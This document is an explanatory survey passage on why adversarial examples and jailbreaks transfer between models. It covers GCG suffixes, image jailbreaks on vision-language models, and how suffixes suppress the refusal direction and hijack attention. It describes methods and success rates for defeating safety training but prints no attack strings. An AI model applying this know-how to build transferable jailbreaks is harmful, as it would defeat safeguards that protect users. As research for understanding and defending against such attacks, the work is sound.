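
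To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images. Five designs is a small sample, but the researchers also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify from them. Nakkiran's images also show that some adversarial examples have another cause, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

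The closest parallel in text is the set of triggers that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019, which matched words that happened to correlate with one label throughout a dataset. A jailbreak suffix is harder to explain this way. It would have to contain something that correlates with compliance in the training data of several companies, and it is not obvious what that would be in a string of gibberish.

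*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the shared weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so a change aimed at one disturbs others. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on the same data tend to have similar overlaps. When the researchers removed superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. On this account, an attack exploits a side effect of compression, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think it exploits a pattern that really predicts the answer. Both accounts trace transfer to the training data, so transfer alone does not show which is right.

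### When models do not share a weakness

Adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers, but *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that two accurate but vulnerable models need not share them.

To explain why transfer is so common, they first measured how far apart different models' decision boundaries are. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. Starting from images of handwritten digits, they moved in the direction of an adversarial change and recorded where each model's answer flipped. With two neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the starting image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. An attack of size 5 goes well past both. When the second network was trained to resist such attacks, the gap between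 the boundaries grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop transfer. This also helps explain why the larger distortions in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiment transferred so much better than the smaller ones.

The boundaries can lie close together because of the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that uses no proxy model. They calculated the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted every image a little towards the other digit's average.

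| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A shift of this kind provably fools a model with some probability if the model's internal features preserve the direction between the two averages well enough. The convolutional network did not meet this condition, and it resisted the shift best.

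The researchers then built a case in which transfer failed. They changed two pixels in the centre of each image so that one was positive and the other negative in a 3, while both had the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, cannot use them. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the product identifies the digit perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial images worked on the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred between the two kinds of model before the pixels were changed.

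This fits the explanation Ilyas and colleagues gave two years later, that two models share adversarial examples when they have learned to rely on the same features. Vulnerability alone is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues' example is artificial, and they left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. But it means a model can be vulnerable to direct attack and still resist attacks built on a proxy.

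### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect should survive the move to another model. An attacker who wants a classifier to make a mistake tries to raise its loss, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker can compute only the proxy's gradient, $g_P$, so the best small change of size $\varepsilon$ follows that direction. Its effect on a target with gradient $g_T$ is approximately

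$$\text{rise in the target's loss} \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\lVert g_T\rVert$ is the length of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the target's gradient has length 5 and the cosine is 0.6. The transferred attack raises the loss by about 0.3. An attack built directly on the target would raise it by 0.5.

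The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to attacks from any proxy, while the angle between the target's and proxy's gradients measures how well that proxy stands in for the target. A transferred attack can therefore fail because the target is insensitive or because the proxy is a poor match, and the success rate alone does not show which.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the proxy's loss would change if someone retrained it on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may have found a weakness that exists only in that copy. The loss tends to vary more for complex models, which have more freedom to fit their training data, so simpler classifiers were usually better proxies. Simpler versions of each kind of model also had smaller gradients and were harder to fool as targets. The suspicion that suffixes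 overfit to their proxies is related, but that overfitting would happen during the search for a suffix, not during the proxy's training.

The formula does not apply neatly to chatbots. It assumes a small change or a nearly linear loss function, but a suffix search replaces whole tokens. Models with different tokenizers also have gradients whose entries do not match. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) lists all three explanations from this earlier literature and notes that its study concerns language rather than images.

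### The same function in different coordinates

Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two research teams failed to transfer image jailbreaks between chatbots that accept pictures. To explain this difference, Gupta and colleagues proposed that attacks on the input can transfer because models compute similar functions of the input, while attacks on a model's internal numbers usually fail on other models because each model arranges those numbers differently.

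Their proof uses a very simple model,

$$f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x).$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the model's representation of the input, a list of internal numbers, and $w$ is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. A second model uses the same representation in different coordinates, much as two maps of one town can have different grids. If $Q$ is an invertible matrix, the second model has

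$$\tilde\varphi(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w.$$

The two changes cancel, so the models give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\varphi(x)) = w\cdot QQ^{-1}\varphi(x) = f(x).$$

If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the attack has the same effect on both models because they agree on every input.

If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second model's output changes by

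$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot Q\delta.$$

The two effects are equal only if $w\cdot Q\delta = w\cdot\delta$, and for most choices of $Q$ they are not.

For example, suppose each model represents an input with two numbers. Let $w=(1,0)$, so that the first model's output is its first number, and let $Q$ swap the two numbers. If the first model represents an input as $(3,5)$, the second represents it as $(5,3)$ and outputs its second number, so both output 3. Adding $(1,0)$ to each representation raises the first model's output to 4 but leaves the second model's at 3.

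Real models have thousands of internal dimensions, which makes an accidental match even less likely. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best internal attack on the first model affects the second about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as strongly on average, ignoring sign. With 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 1.2%, and half the time the attack pushes the output the wrong way.

The proof makes the contrast clear, but it assumes that the two models compute the same function, in which case an input that misleads one must mislead the other. Vicuna and GPT-4 compute different functions, so the proof does not explain why they would respond alike to a string of gibberish that was in neither model's training data. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Their argument is most useful for its predictions about attacks on internal numbers,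 which they then tested.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

The first test used ten image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting points. Gupta and colleagues looked for a single change that would make the networks mistake images of one class for another. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. Changes to the numbers inside the networks worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on others. Those made at the first internal layer occasionally transferred a little, perhaps because the networks still differ little at that depth.

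For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors fed directly into the model in place of token embeddings, so users can't type them into a chatbot. They optimised soft prompts to produce harmful answers on eight language models and tried each on other models whose embeddings had the same length. The soft prompts had almost no effect on the other models. Even on the models they were optimised for, the results depended heavily on the random starting point, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude.

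If separate coordinates prevent transfer, attacks on internal numbers should transfer between models that share the same coordinates. Gupta and colleagues made 13 closely related models by training one small Llama model further on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of effectiveness.

The researchers compared the models' internal representations of text in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' lists of numbers for the same text match, coordinate by coordinate. It was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of relationships among many texts and does not change if one model's coordinates are rotated. It was above 0.99 for the related models, but some independent pairs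 also reached 0.99. Two models can therefore organise texts in almost the same way while using quite different coordinates. The proof predicts that text attacks will transfer between such models but soft prompts will not.

### Image jailbreaks

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, a connector converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the reply. In the failed transfer attempts, the attacker had optimised a picture to make the vision-language model comply with accompanying harmful requests.

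*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the larger of the two studies and covers more than 40 open models. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost none had any effect on another model. Sharing a vision encoder, a language model or the same kind of safety training made no difference. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group.

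The researchers then tried an easier test, using models that were near-copies of each other. They built four models from identical starting parts and gave three of them extra training data. A picture optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Further training also weakened the effect. A picture made for a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

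The attack failed completely on one near-copy. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training the rest, whereas the attacked model's developers had trained everything together. Even pictures optimised on eight very similar models failed on it, though they worked almost perfectly on the other near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is probably critical.

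They also suggested that a picture gives the search too much freedom. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible forms, while a picture of the size they used has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many options, a search can always find a picture tailored to the models it was given, which would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. But this freedom is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adversarial pictures for classifiers also have an enormous number of possible forms, and those do transfer.

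Gupta and colleagues think the connector explains the failures. It passes numbers into the language model without going through a vocabulary, so an adversarial picture acts much like a soft prompt. They compared several models just after the connector and found no pair that represented the same pictures similarly. Attacks did transfer when they bypassed the connector and directly optimised the numbers that the language model receives from it.

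As a further check, researchers optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them, without images, on 14 others. Some suffixes succeeded on up to 100% of requests to a new model. Success was generally higher when the new model contained the same language model as the pair used for optimisation, and the vision components did not seem to matter. Transferred text therefore worked on the same models that had resisted transferred images.

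This explanation has a weakness. A picture is also an input, and a user can upload one as easily as typing a sentence. If two chatbots computed similar functions of their pictures, the proof would predict perfect transfer regardless of where the connector is. Calling the picture an internal attack only relabels the problem unless there is an independent reason to expect chatbots to differ from one another in how they respond to unusual pictures. The measurements after the connector provide part of that reason. However, Gupta and colleagues did not study models that handle pictures and text together from the start, which is the kind used in the other failed attempt. They suspect that those models also represent pictures in dissimilar ways, but they have not tested this.

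A newer result shows that image jailbreaks do sometimes transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised an image on one open model with about seven billion weights and tested it on others.

| Target | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five other open models, average on AdvBench | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
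| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The attack also changed the wording of the request, so the picture accounts for only part of its success. On a different set of requests and four of the open models, the changed wording alone succeeded 40.8% of the time and the full attack 71.8%. The picture added the other 31 points, so its effect did transfer to models from other families.

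The attack essentially failed on the two largest commercial models. The published percentages suggest a test of about 50 requests, so GPT-5's rise from 24% to 26% would be a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the attack than without it. Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to size. They estimate that these models are at least ten times larger than the proxy, and in their tests on open models, attacks generally transferred less well to larger targets. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the small open models in safety training and perhaps in filters, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. The rates without an attack are high partly because the researchers left out the most harmful requests when testing commercial models.

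### Models that group the same prompts together

Angell and colleagues studied which pairs of models share jailbreaks, rather than what kind of attack transfers. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. These form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction of transfer counts separately. They gave each model 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to the requests in StrongREJECT.

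To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour links found in both models}}{\text{neighbour links found in either model}}.$$

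Suppose we compare only the three prompts closest to "how do I boil an egg?" in each of two models. In one model, they are about poaching eggs, cooking rice and baking bread. In the other, they are about poaching eggs, cooking rice and buying eggs. Two of the four different prompts appear in both lists, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5. In the study, which uses 100 neighbours per prompt, a score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of them, and few pairs scored higher.

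The measure compares only which prompts are close together, not their coordinates, so the two models can have different numbers of dimensions. Because the prompts are harmless, it also largely leaves out how each model handles refusals.

The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They defined strength as the prompt's average score over ten answers, and success as a highest score of at least 0.5. They measured prediction with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

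No highly similar pair of models in this sample had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, although only six models were that large and three of them were 70-billion-weight versions of Llama.

The AUROC can be high even when few prompts transfer. If only 1% of prompts succeed against a well-protected target, and they are the ones that were strongest on the proxy, the AUROC will be close to 1 but an attacker will still fail most of the time. The finding is about whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, not how vulnerable either one is. Most of the prompts came from ready-made jailbreak methods, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about suffixes that a search program has fitted to one proxy.

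Similar models often share a background, such as the same developer, training data or safety training method, and any of these could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. To test the effect of similarity itself, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and changed how similar they were by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. The imitating model never learned from the other's answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

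Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest rise was between a Qwen and a Gemma model, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per hundred to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model also became more effective on the model it had imitated. This was true for both the fixed set of prompts and the GCG suffixes made on the imitating models, at every level of strength tested. The result makes it more plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped the 2023 suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5.

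So imitation can cause transfer, but it is less certain that greater similarity was the reason. Similarity jumped early in the process and then levelled off, and transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Alternatively, imitation may have made the two models' answers more alike in many ways at once, and the change in neighbours was one result of this. In that case, the experiment supports Gupta and colleagues' explanation as much as Angell and colleagues' own.

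### Do the two accounts conflict?

Two findings about text attacks appear to conflict. In Gupta and colleagues' proof, a text attack transfers perfectly however different the two models' internal coordinates are. Angell and colleagues found that text jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models with similar representations, and they describe jailbreaks as exploiting "shared representation spaces". If representations do not matter for text attacks, it is odd that their similarity predicts transfer.

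Most of the conflict disappears once the two meanings of "similar" are separated. Gupta and colleagues' proof concerns exact coordinates, and Angell and colleagues measured which prompts a model treats as alike. Rotating a model's coordinates changes every internal number but leaves all the distances between prompts as they were:

$$\lVert Q^{-1}a - Q^{-1}b\rVert = \lVert a-b\rVert \quad \text{if } Q \text{ is a rotation}.$$

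Two models that differ only by a rotation therefore have identical lists of neighbours and a similarity of 1 on Angell and colleagues' measure. Both accounts predict that text attacks would transfer between them and that soft prompts would generally fail.

The proof may help explain why some dissimilar pairs share jailbreaks, because $Q$ does not have to be a rotation and can stretch some coordinates more than others. Suppose a model represents three prompts as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second. If another model stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the second prompt moves to $(10,0)$ and the third becomes the nearest. The output weights can shrink to compensate, so both models still compute the same function. Their neighbour lists differ, but a text attack would work equally well on both. Nobody has shown that this happens in the dissimilar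 pairs with strong transfer. A simpler possibility is that those models were so easy to jailbreak that the same crude prompts worked on both.

Two models might group the same prompts together as neighbours but refuse different ones, because the output depends on the weights $w$ as well as on the representation. The study found no such pair, which suggests that models that organise ordinary text in the same way also tend to make similar decisions about refusals. However, the pairs in the study may have had similar safety training. A fair test would compare models with closely matched neighbours and deliberately different rules about what to refuse.

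The accounts differ in what they imply for the future. Both papers discuss the hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as they improve. If the groupings alone converge, text jailbreaks should transfer more easily over time, while attacks on internal numbers should stay specific to one model. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that the internal geometry will converge too, and that even image jailbreaks might then transfer widely. The failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives no sign of this yet.

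### What remains unexplained

The largest gap in this explanation concerns strange inputs such as GCG suffixes, which are strings of unrelated fragments. Training makes models respond similarly to text like their training data, and Angell and colleagues measured similarity on ordinary requests. A GCG suffix resembles neither, so two models can respond similarly to every normal sentence and quite differently to the suffix. Non-robust features would explain why gibberish suffixes transfer if the suffixes contained patterns that models had learned from real text, but Ilyas and colleagues' evidence is about images.

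Transfer also varies far more than either account would suggest. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on vision-language models, the same suffix could fail on every request to one new model and succeed on every request to another. Sharing an underlying language model explained some of the difference. The rest is unexplained, even though the models came from one research suite and had much in common.

An attack may also transfer from model A to model B but not from B to A, particularly if B has weaker safety training. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry, and Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions in their main comparison. The older formula from Demontis and colleagues handles this better because it includes the target's sensitivity as a separate term.

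Neither account lets anyone predict whether a prompt will work on a particular commercial model. Measuring neighbours requires the model's internal numbers, which the company keeps secret. An outsider can compare two models' answers, but the studies do not establish how closely those answers must match before jailbreaks transfer.

Similar training data may not be the main reason that models share jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 models trained on 25 data recipes. For each pair, the researchers took the 10% of prompts to which one model was most vulnerable and calculated a transfer ratio, where a value near 1 means that the other model was about as vulnerable to them. The average was 0.994 for the most closely matched pairs, which the researchers call "MZ twins" after identical human twins. It was 0.931 for other pairs with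 the same recipe and 0.918 for pairs with different recipes. The ratio was thus only 0.013 lower when the recipes differed, compared with the drop of 0.063 from twins to other same-recipe pairs. If similar data were the main reason for transfer, changing the recipe should have made a larger difference, although the recipes may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

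## What happens inside a model when a transferred prompt works?

A suffix that gets a harmful answer must change the activations a model computes before it writes its first word. Researchers can record these activations in open models, and the clearest pattern so far is that successful suffixes weaken an internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. Most of the evidence comes from suffixes made for one request and reused on other requests to the same model, with much less from suffixes transferred between models.

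### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activations at the end of harmful requests and of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

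$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j.$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for the $i$th of $n$ harmful requests, and $g_j$ is the list for the $j$th of $m$ harmless ones. The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common and leaves the difference, $v$, which is the refusal direction. Each layer has its own version, and the researchers kept the one that had the most effect on the model's behaviour.

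The refusal direction is a difference in average activations, and such a difference might not affect what a model does. Arditi and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the activations in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

A toy model with two activations shows what erasing and adding mean. If harmful requests average $(2,2)$ and harmless ones average $(1,2)$, the refusal direction is $(1,0)$, and only the first number matters for refusals. Erasing the direction from a harmful request at $(3,1)$ gives $(0,1)$. Adding it to a harmless request at $(1,2)$ gives $(2,2)$, the average for harmful requests.

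Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusing an unclear request. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Steering a model with any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

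*Minionese* also covers research that distinguishes whether a model represents a request as harmful from whether it refuses. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The refusal direction is therefore best treated as a rough measure of how close a model is to refusing. A low reading does not mean that the suffix has stopped the model from representing the harm.

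### Measuring the effect of a suffix

In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) used this gauge to study why some suffixes work and others fail. They took 100 harmful requests and four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran GCG 100 times per request on each model, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and also tried the suffixes on the other requests. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

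Many suffixes worked on some requests, while hardly any worked on others. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on different ones, which would be surprising if each suffix were specific to a single request.

The researchers defined three quantities to explain this pattern. Let $a$ be the activations at the end of a request on its own, and $b$ the activations when a suffix follows the request. The dot product $a\cdot v$ multiplies the matching entries of $a$ and $v$ and adds the results.

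Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction:

$$c = a\cdot v.$$

Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation:

$$\Delta = a\cdot v - b\cdot v.$$

Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activations in every other direction. Write $a_\perp$ and $b_\perp$ for what is left of $a$ and $b$ after removing the part that lies along $v$. Then

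$$\delta = \lVert b_\perp - a_\perp\rVert.$$

In the toy model, the harmful request at $(3,1)$ has a refusal connectivity of 3. Suppose one suffix moves it to $(1,5)$. The push is $3-1=2$, which brings the request down to the level of a typical harmless one, and the orthogonal shift is $5-1=4$. Another suffix moves the same request to $(3,5)$, which gives the same orthogonal shift but no push. The second suffix changes the model's activations substantially but, as measured by refusal connectivity, doesn't make a refusal less likely.

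### What predicted success

Ball and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that uses all three quantities together to predict whether a suffix will work on a request. The coefficients in the table are standardised, so each shows the effect of raising one quantity by one standard deviation while the others stay at their averages. A positive coefficient means raising that quantity makes success more likely.

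| Suffixes made on → tried on | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → same model | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna → same model | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2 → same model | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2 → same model | 1.06 | −0.18* | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2 → Qwen2.5 | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 → Llama-3.2 | −0.99* | −1.64* | 1.59* |

An asterisk marks a coefficient that chance could easily explain.

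Within each of the four models, suffixes with more push succeeded more often. In Llama-3.2, the coefficient is 1.06, so one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by $e^{1.06}\approx 2.9$. In Llama-2, the coefficient is 3.61, and the same increase multiplies the odds by about 37. If a suffix would otherwise have a 1% chance of working, this increase raises that chance to about 3% in Llama-3.2 and about 27% in Llama-2.

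Refusal connectivity mattered most in Vicuna, where requests that already activated the refusal direction strongly were much harder to jailbreak. Vicuna also had the widest spread on this measure, and it answers some harmful requests even without a suffix. The researchers learned almost nothing from the measure in Llama-3.2.

The role of orthogonal shift is unsettled. In the October 2025 version of the paper, a larger shift was associated with more success in all four models, but that version had only 100 suffixes each for Vicuna and Llama-2. When the analysis used 10,000 suffixes each and accounted for differences in strength among requests and among suffixes, a larger shift was associated with less success in both models. Suffix push had a positive coefficient in both versions of the joint analysis, so its association with success is the more reliable finding.

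Similarity in meaning between a new request and the one a suffix was made for was a weak guide to whether the suffix would work. When Ball and colleagues added this similarity to the analysis, its coefficients ran from −0.05 to 0.62, far below those for suffix push. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, reports a similar result for Mistral-7B, where suffixes made for one category of harm often worked better on other categories than on their own. Both results fit the idea that a suffix acts on a general tendency to refuse.

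Erasing the refusal direction stops most refusals, so a suffix that prevents a refusal will usually have weakened that direction too. Some link between suffix push and success is therefore expected, and its size is more informative than its existence. By a standard estimate, the three quantities and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success in Qwen2.5 but only 19% in Llama-3.2, so other factors account for most of the difference between suffixes that work and suffixes that fail in Llama-3.2. Ball and colleagues also ran interventions based on these measures, and the results supported the correlations.

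### How a suffix displaces the request

Suffix push describes the change in the model's activations but not how the suffix causes it. Arditi and colleagues studied this with one suffix on one model of 1.8 billion weights. They found that the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request, but a single example can't show that this is typical.

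Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied far more suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the markers that chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. The model processes these markers last, so the first word of its reply depends heavily on the information they carry from the rest of the prompt.

The researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text caused failures only occasionally.

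The suffix must do more than get the model to begin with an affirmative opening such as "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves and blocked this route again, over 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. If the suffix used the route only to produce the opening, supplying it should have let the attacks succeed. The suffix's other effects may be why training against supplied openings only partly protected Llama-2 from GCG.

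They also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired each of 300 failed attacks with a successful attack on the same request, then replaced the attention heads' outputs at the markers in the failed attack with those from the successful one. This was enough to turn most of the failures into successes. The decisive change therefore happens in a few tokens just before the reply, which fits the evidence that safety training is shallow.

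To compare how much each part of the prompt contributes at that point, the researchers defined a dominance score. If $y$ is the total that a layer's attention heads write at the last marker, and $y_S$ is the part that comes from the suffix, then

$$D_S = \frac{y_S\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. For example, if the total is $(4,0)$, with $(3,1)$ from the suffix and $(1,-1)$ from everything else, the suffix has a dominance of $12/16=0.75$.

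GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written instructions to comply. In successful attacks, the contribution of the harmful request almost vanished. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the layer where it was strongest. A smaller model from the Qwen family showed a similar pattern. The pattern also appeared among attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

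A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The dominance score measures the size of a suffix's contribution but not its content, and Ben-Tov and colleagues left open how dominance relates to the refusal direction. A suffix could outweigh the request, or it could oppose the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues' measure of push does not distinguish between these, because either would lower the activation along $v$.

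### Suffixes that carry a style

A suffix may be less random than it looks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether suffixes can act as features, meaning patterns that a model has learned to use, as Ilyas and colleagues used the term for images. They made suffixes solely to control the format of answers to harmless questions. One produced poems and another produced point-by-point answers.

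On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both suffixes produced the intended format on roughly 87% of harmless requests. But on AdvBench's harmful requests, the suffix for structured answers got harmful content on 67.8%, while the suffix for poems got it on none. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the rates of harmful content were 88.3% and 66.8%.

A suffix can defeat safety training even when nobody selected it for that purpose, but a recognisable style is not enough. Llama-2 went on refusing when the style was a poem, which is also an awkward form for a refusal, so awkwardness alone doesn't explain why a list of numbered steps works.

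Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the model's final activations, just before it chooses the first word of its reply. They tested versions of the suffixes made of unconstrained numbers instead of real tokens. When they added the poem suffix to a harmful request, the activations closely matched those for the request alone, with a correlation of 0.95. With the structured suffix, which was the successful one, they were closer to those for the suffix alone, with a correlation of 0.78. That suffix had largely replaced the request as the main influence on the reply, much as the dominant GCG suffixes did in Gemma.

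The researchers also made suffixes from examples of harmful answers and added them to harmless questions. Several gave the answers a consistent style, such as a tendency to include programming or repeat phrases. Others had no effect that the researchers could recognise. This is the best available evidence that gibberish can carry a pattern learned from real text, which would help explain transfer between models trained on similar text. It does not show that the suffixes that transfer are the ones that carry such patterns.

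### When the suffix reaches another model

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a suffix that worked on the proxy, Llama-2-7B-Chat, but failed on the target, the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. They asked each model to complete a sentence about the prompt's intent, then deleted parts of the prompt to measure how much each part affected the completion.

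Without a suffix, the two words that made the request dangerous accounted for 58% of the total effect on each model. Adding the suffix cut their share to 15% on the proxy, where the suffix accounted for 63%. The target still detected the dangerous request and refused it, with the suffix accounting for only 35% of the effect and the two words for 26%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix had overfitted to the proxy. As a further check, they swapped the two halves of the suffix, which reduced its share on the proxy from 63% to 40%. An effect this sensitive to token order could easily fail in a model with different weights. These detailed figures come from one request, and the method assumes that a model's completion about intent reflects the process that produces its refusals.

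The target's defences seem to matter more than its resemblance to the proxy. When Lin and colleagues tried GCG suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat on other models, the suffixes succeeded on 92.3% of AdvBench requests on Vicuna-13B but on only 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger version of the proxy. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the Vicuna figure is probably too high. But a separate rating of the replies, from 1 (harmless) to 5, confirmed the gap, with averages of 3.23 for Vicuna and 1.05 for Llama-2.

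Ball and colleagues found a related asymmetry between Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes from Llama-3.2, the better defended model, worked on Qwen2.5 more often than suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama-3.2. One possible reason is that only stronger suffixes get past Llama-3.2. Another is that Qwen2.5 is more vulnerable to suffixes from any source. The second reason must account for at least part of the difference, since Qwen2.5 was also easier to jailbreak with suffixes made on the model itself. A well-defended proxy doesn't guarantee good transfer, since GCG had poor results with Llama-3 as the proxy.

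In the easier direction, from Llama-3.2 to Qwen2.5, all three quantities predicted success much as they did for Qwen2.5's own suffixes, but less strongly. The coefficient for suffix push was 1.34, compared with 3.05 within Qwen2.5, and the quantities accounted for 35% of the variation instead of 69%.

In the harder direction, from Qwen2.5 to Llama-3.2, no quantity significantly predicted success. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because very few of these suffixes worked. Yet attackers of commercial models usually face this same combination of a weak proxy and a well-defended target. The analysis of transfer between models covers only this pair, with one billion and three billion weights, and only GCG. Hand-written jailbreaks and newer attacks may work differently inside a model, and the mechanism may also differ in much larger models.

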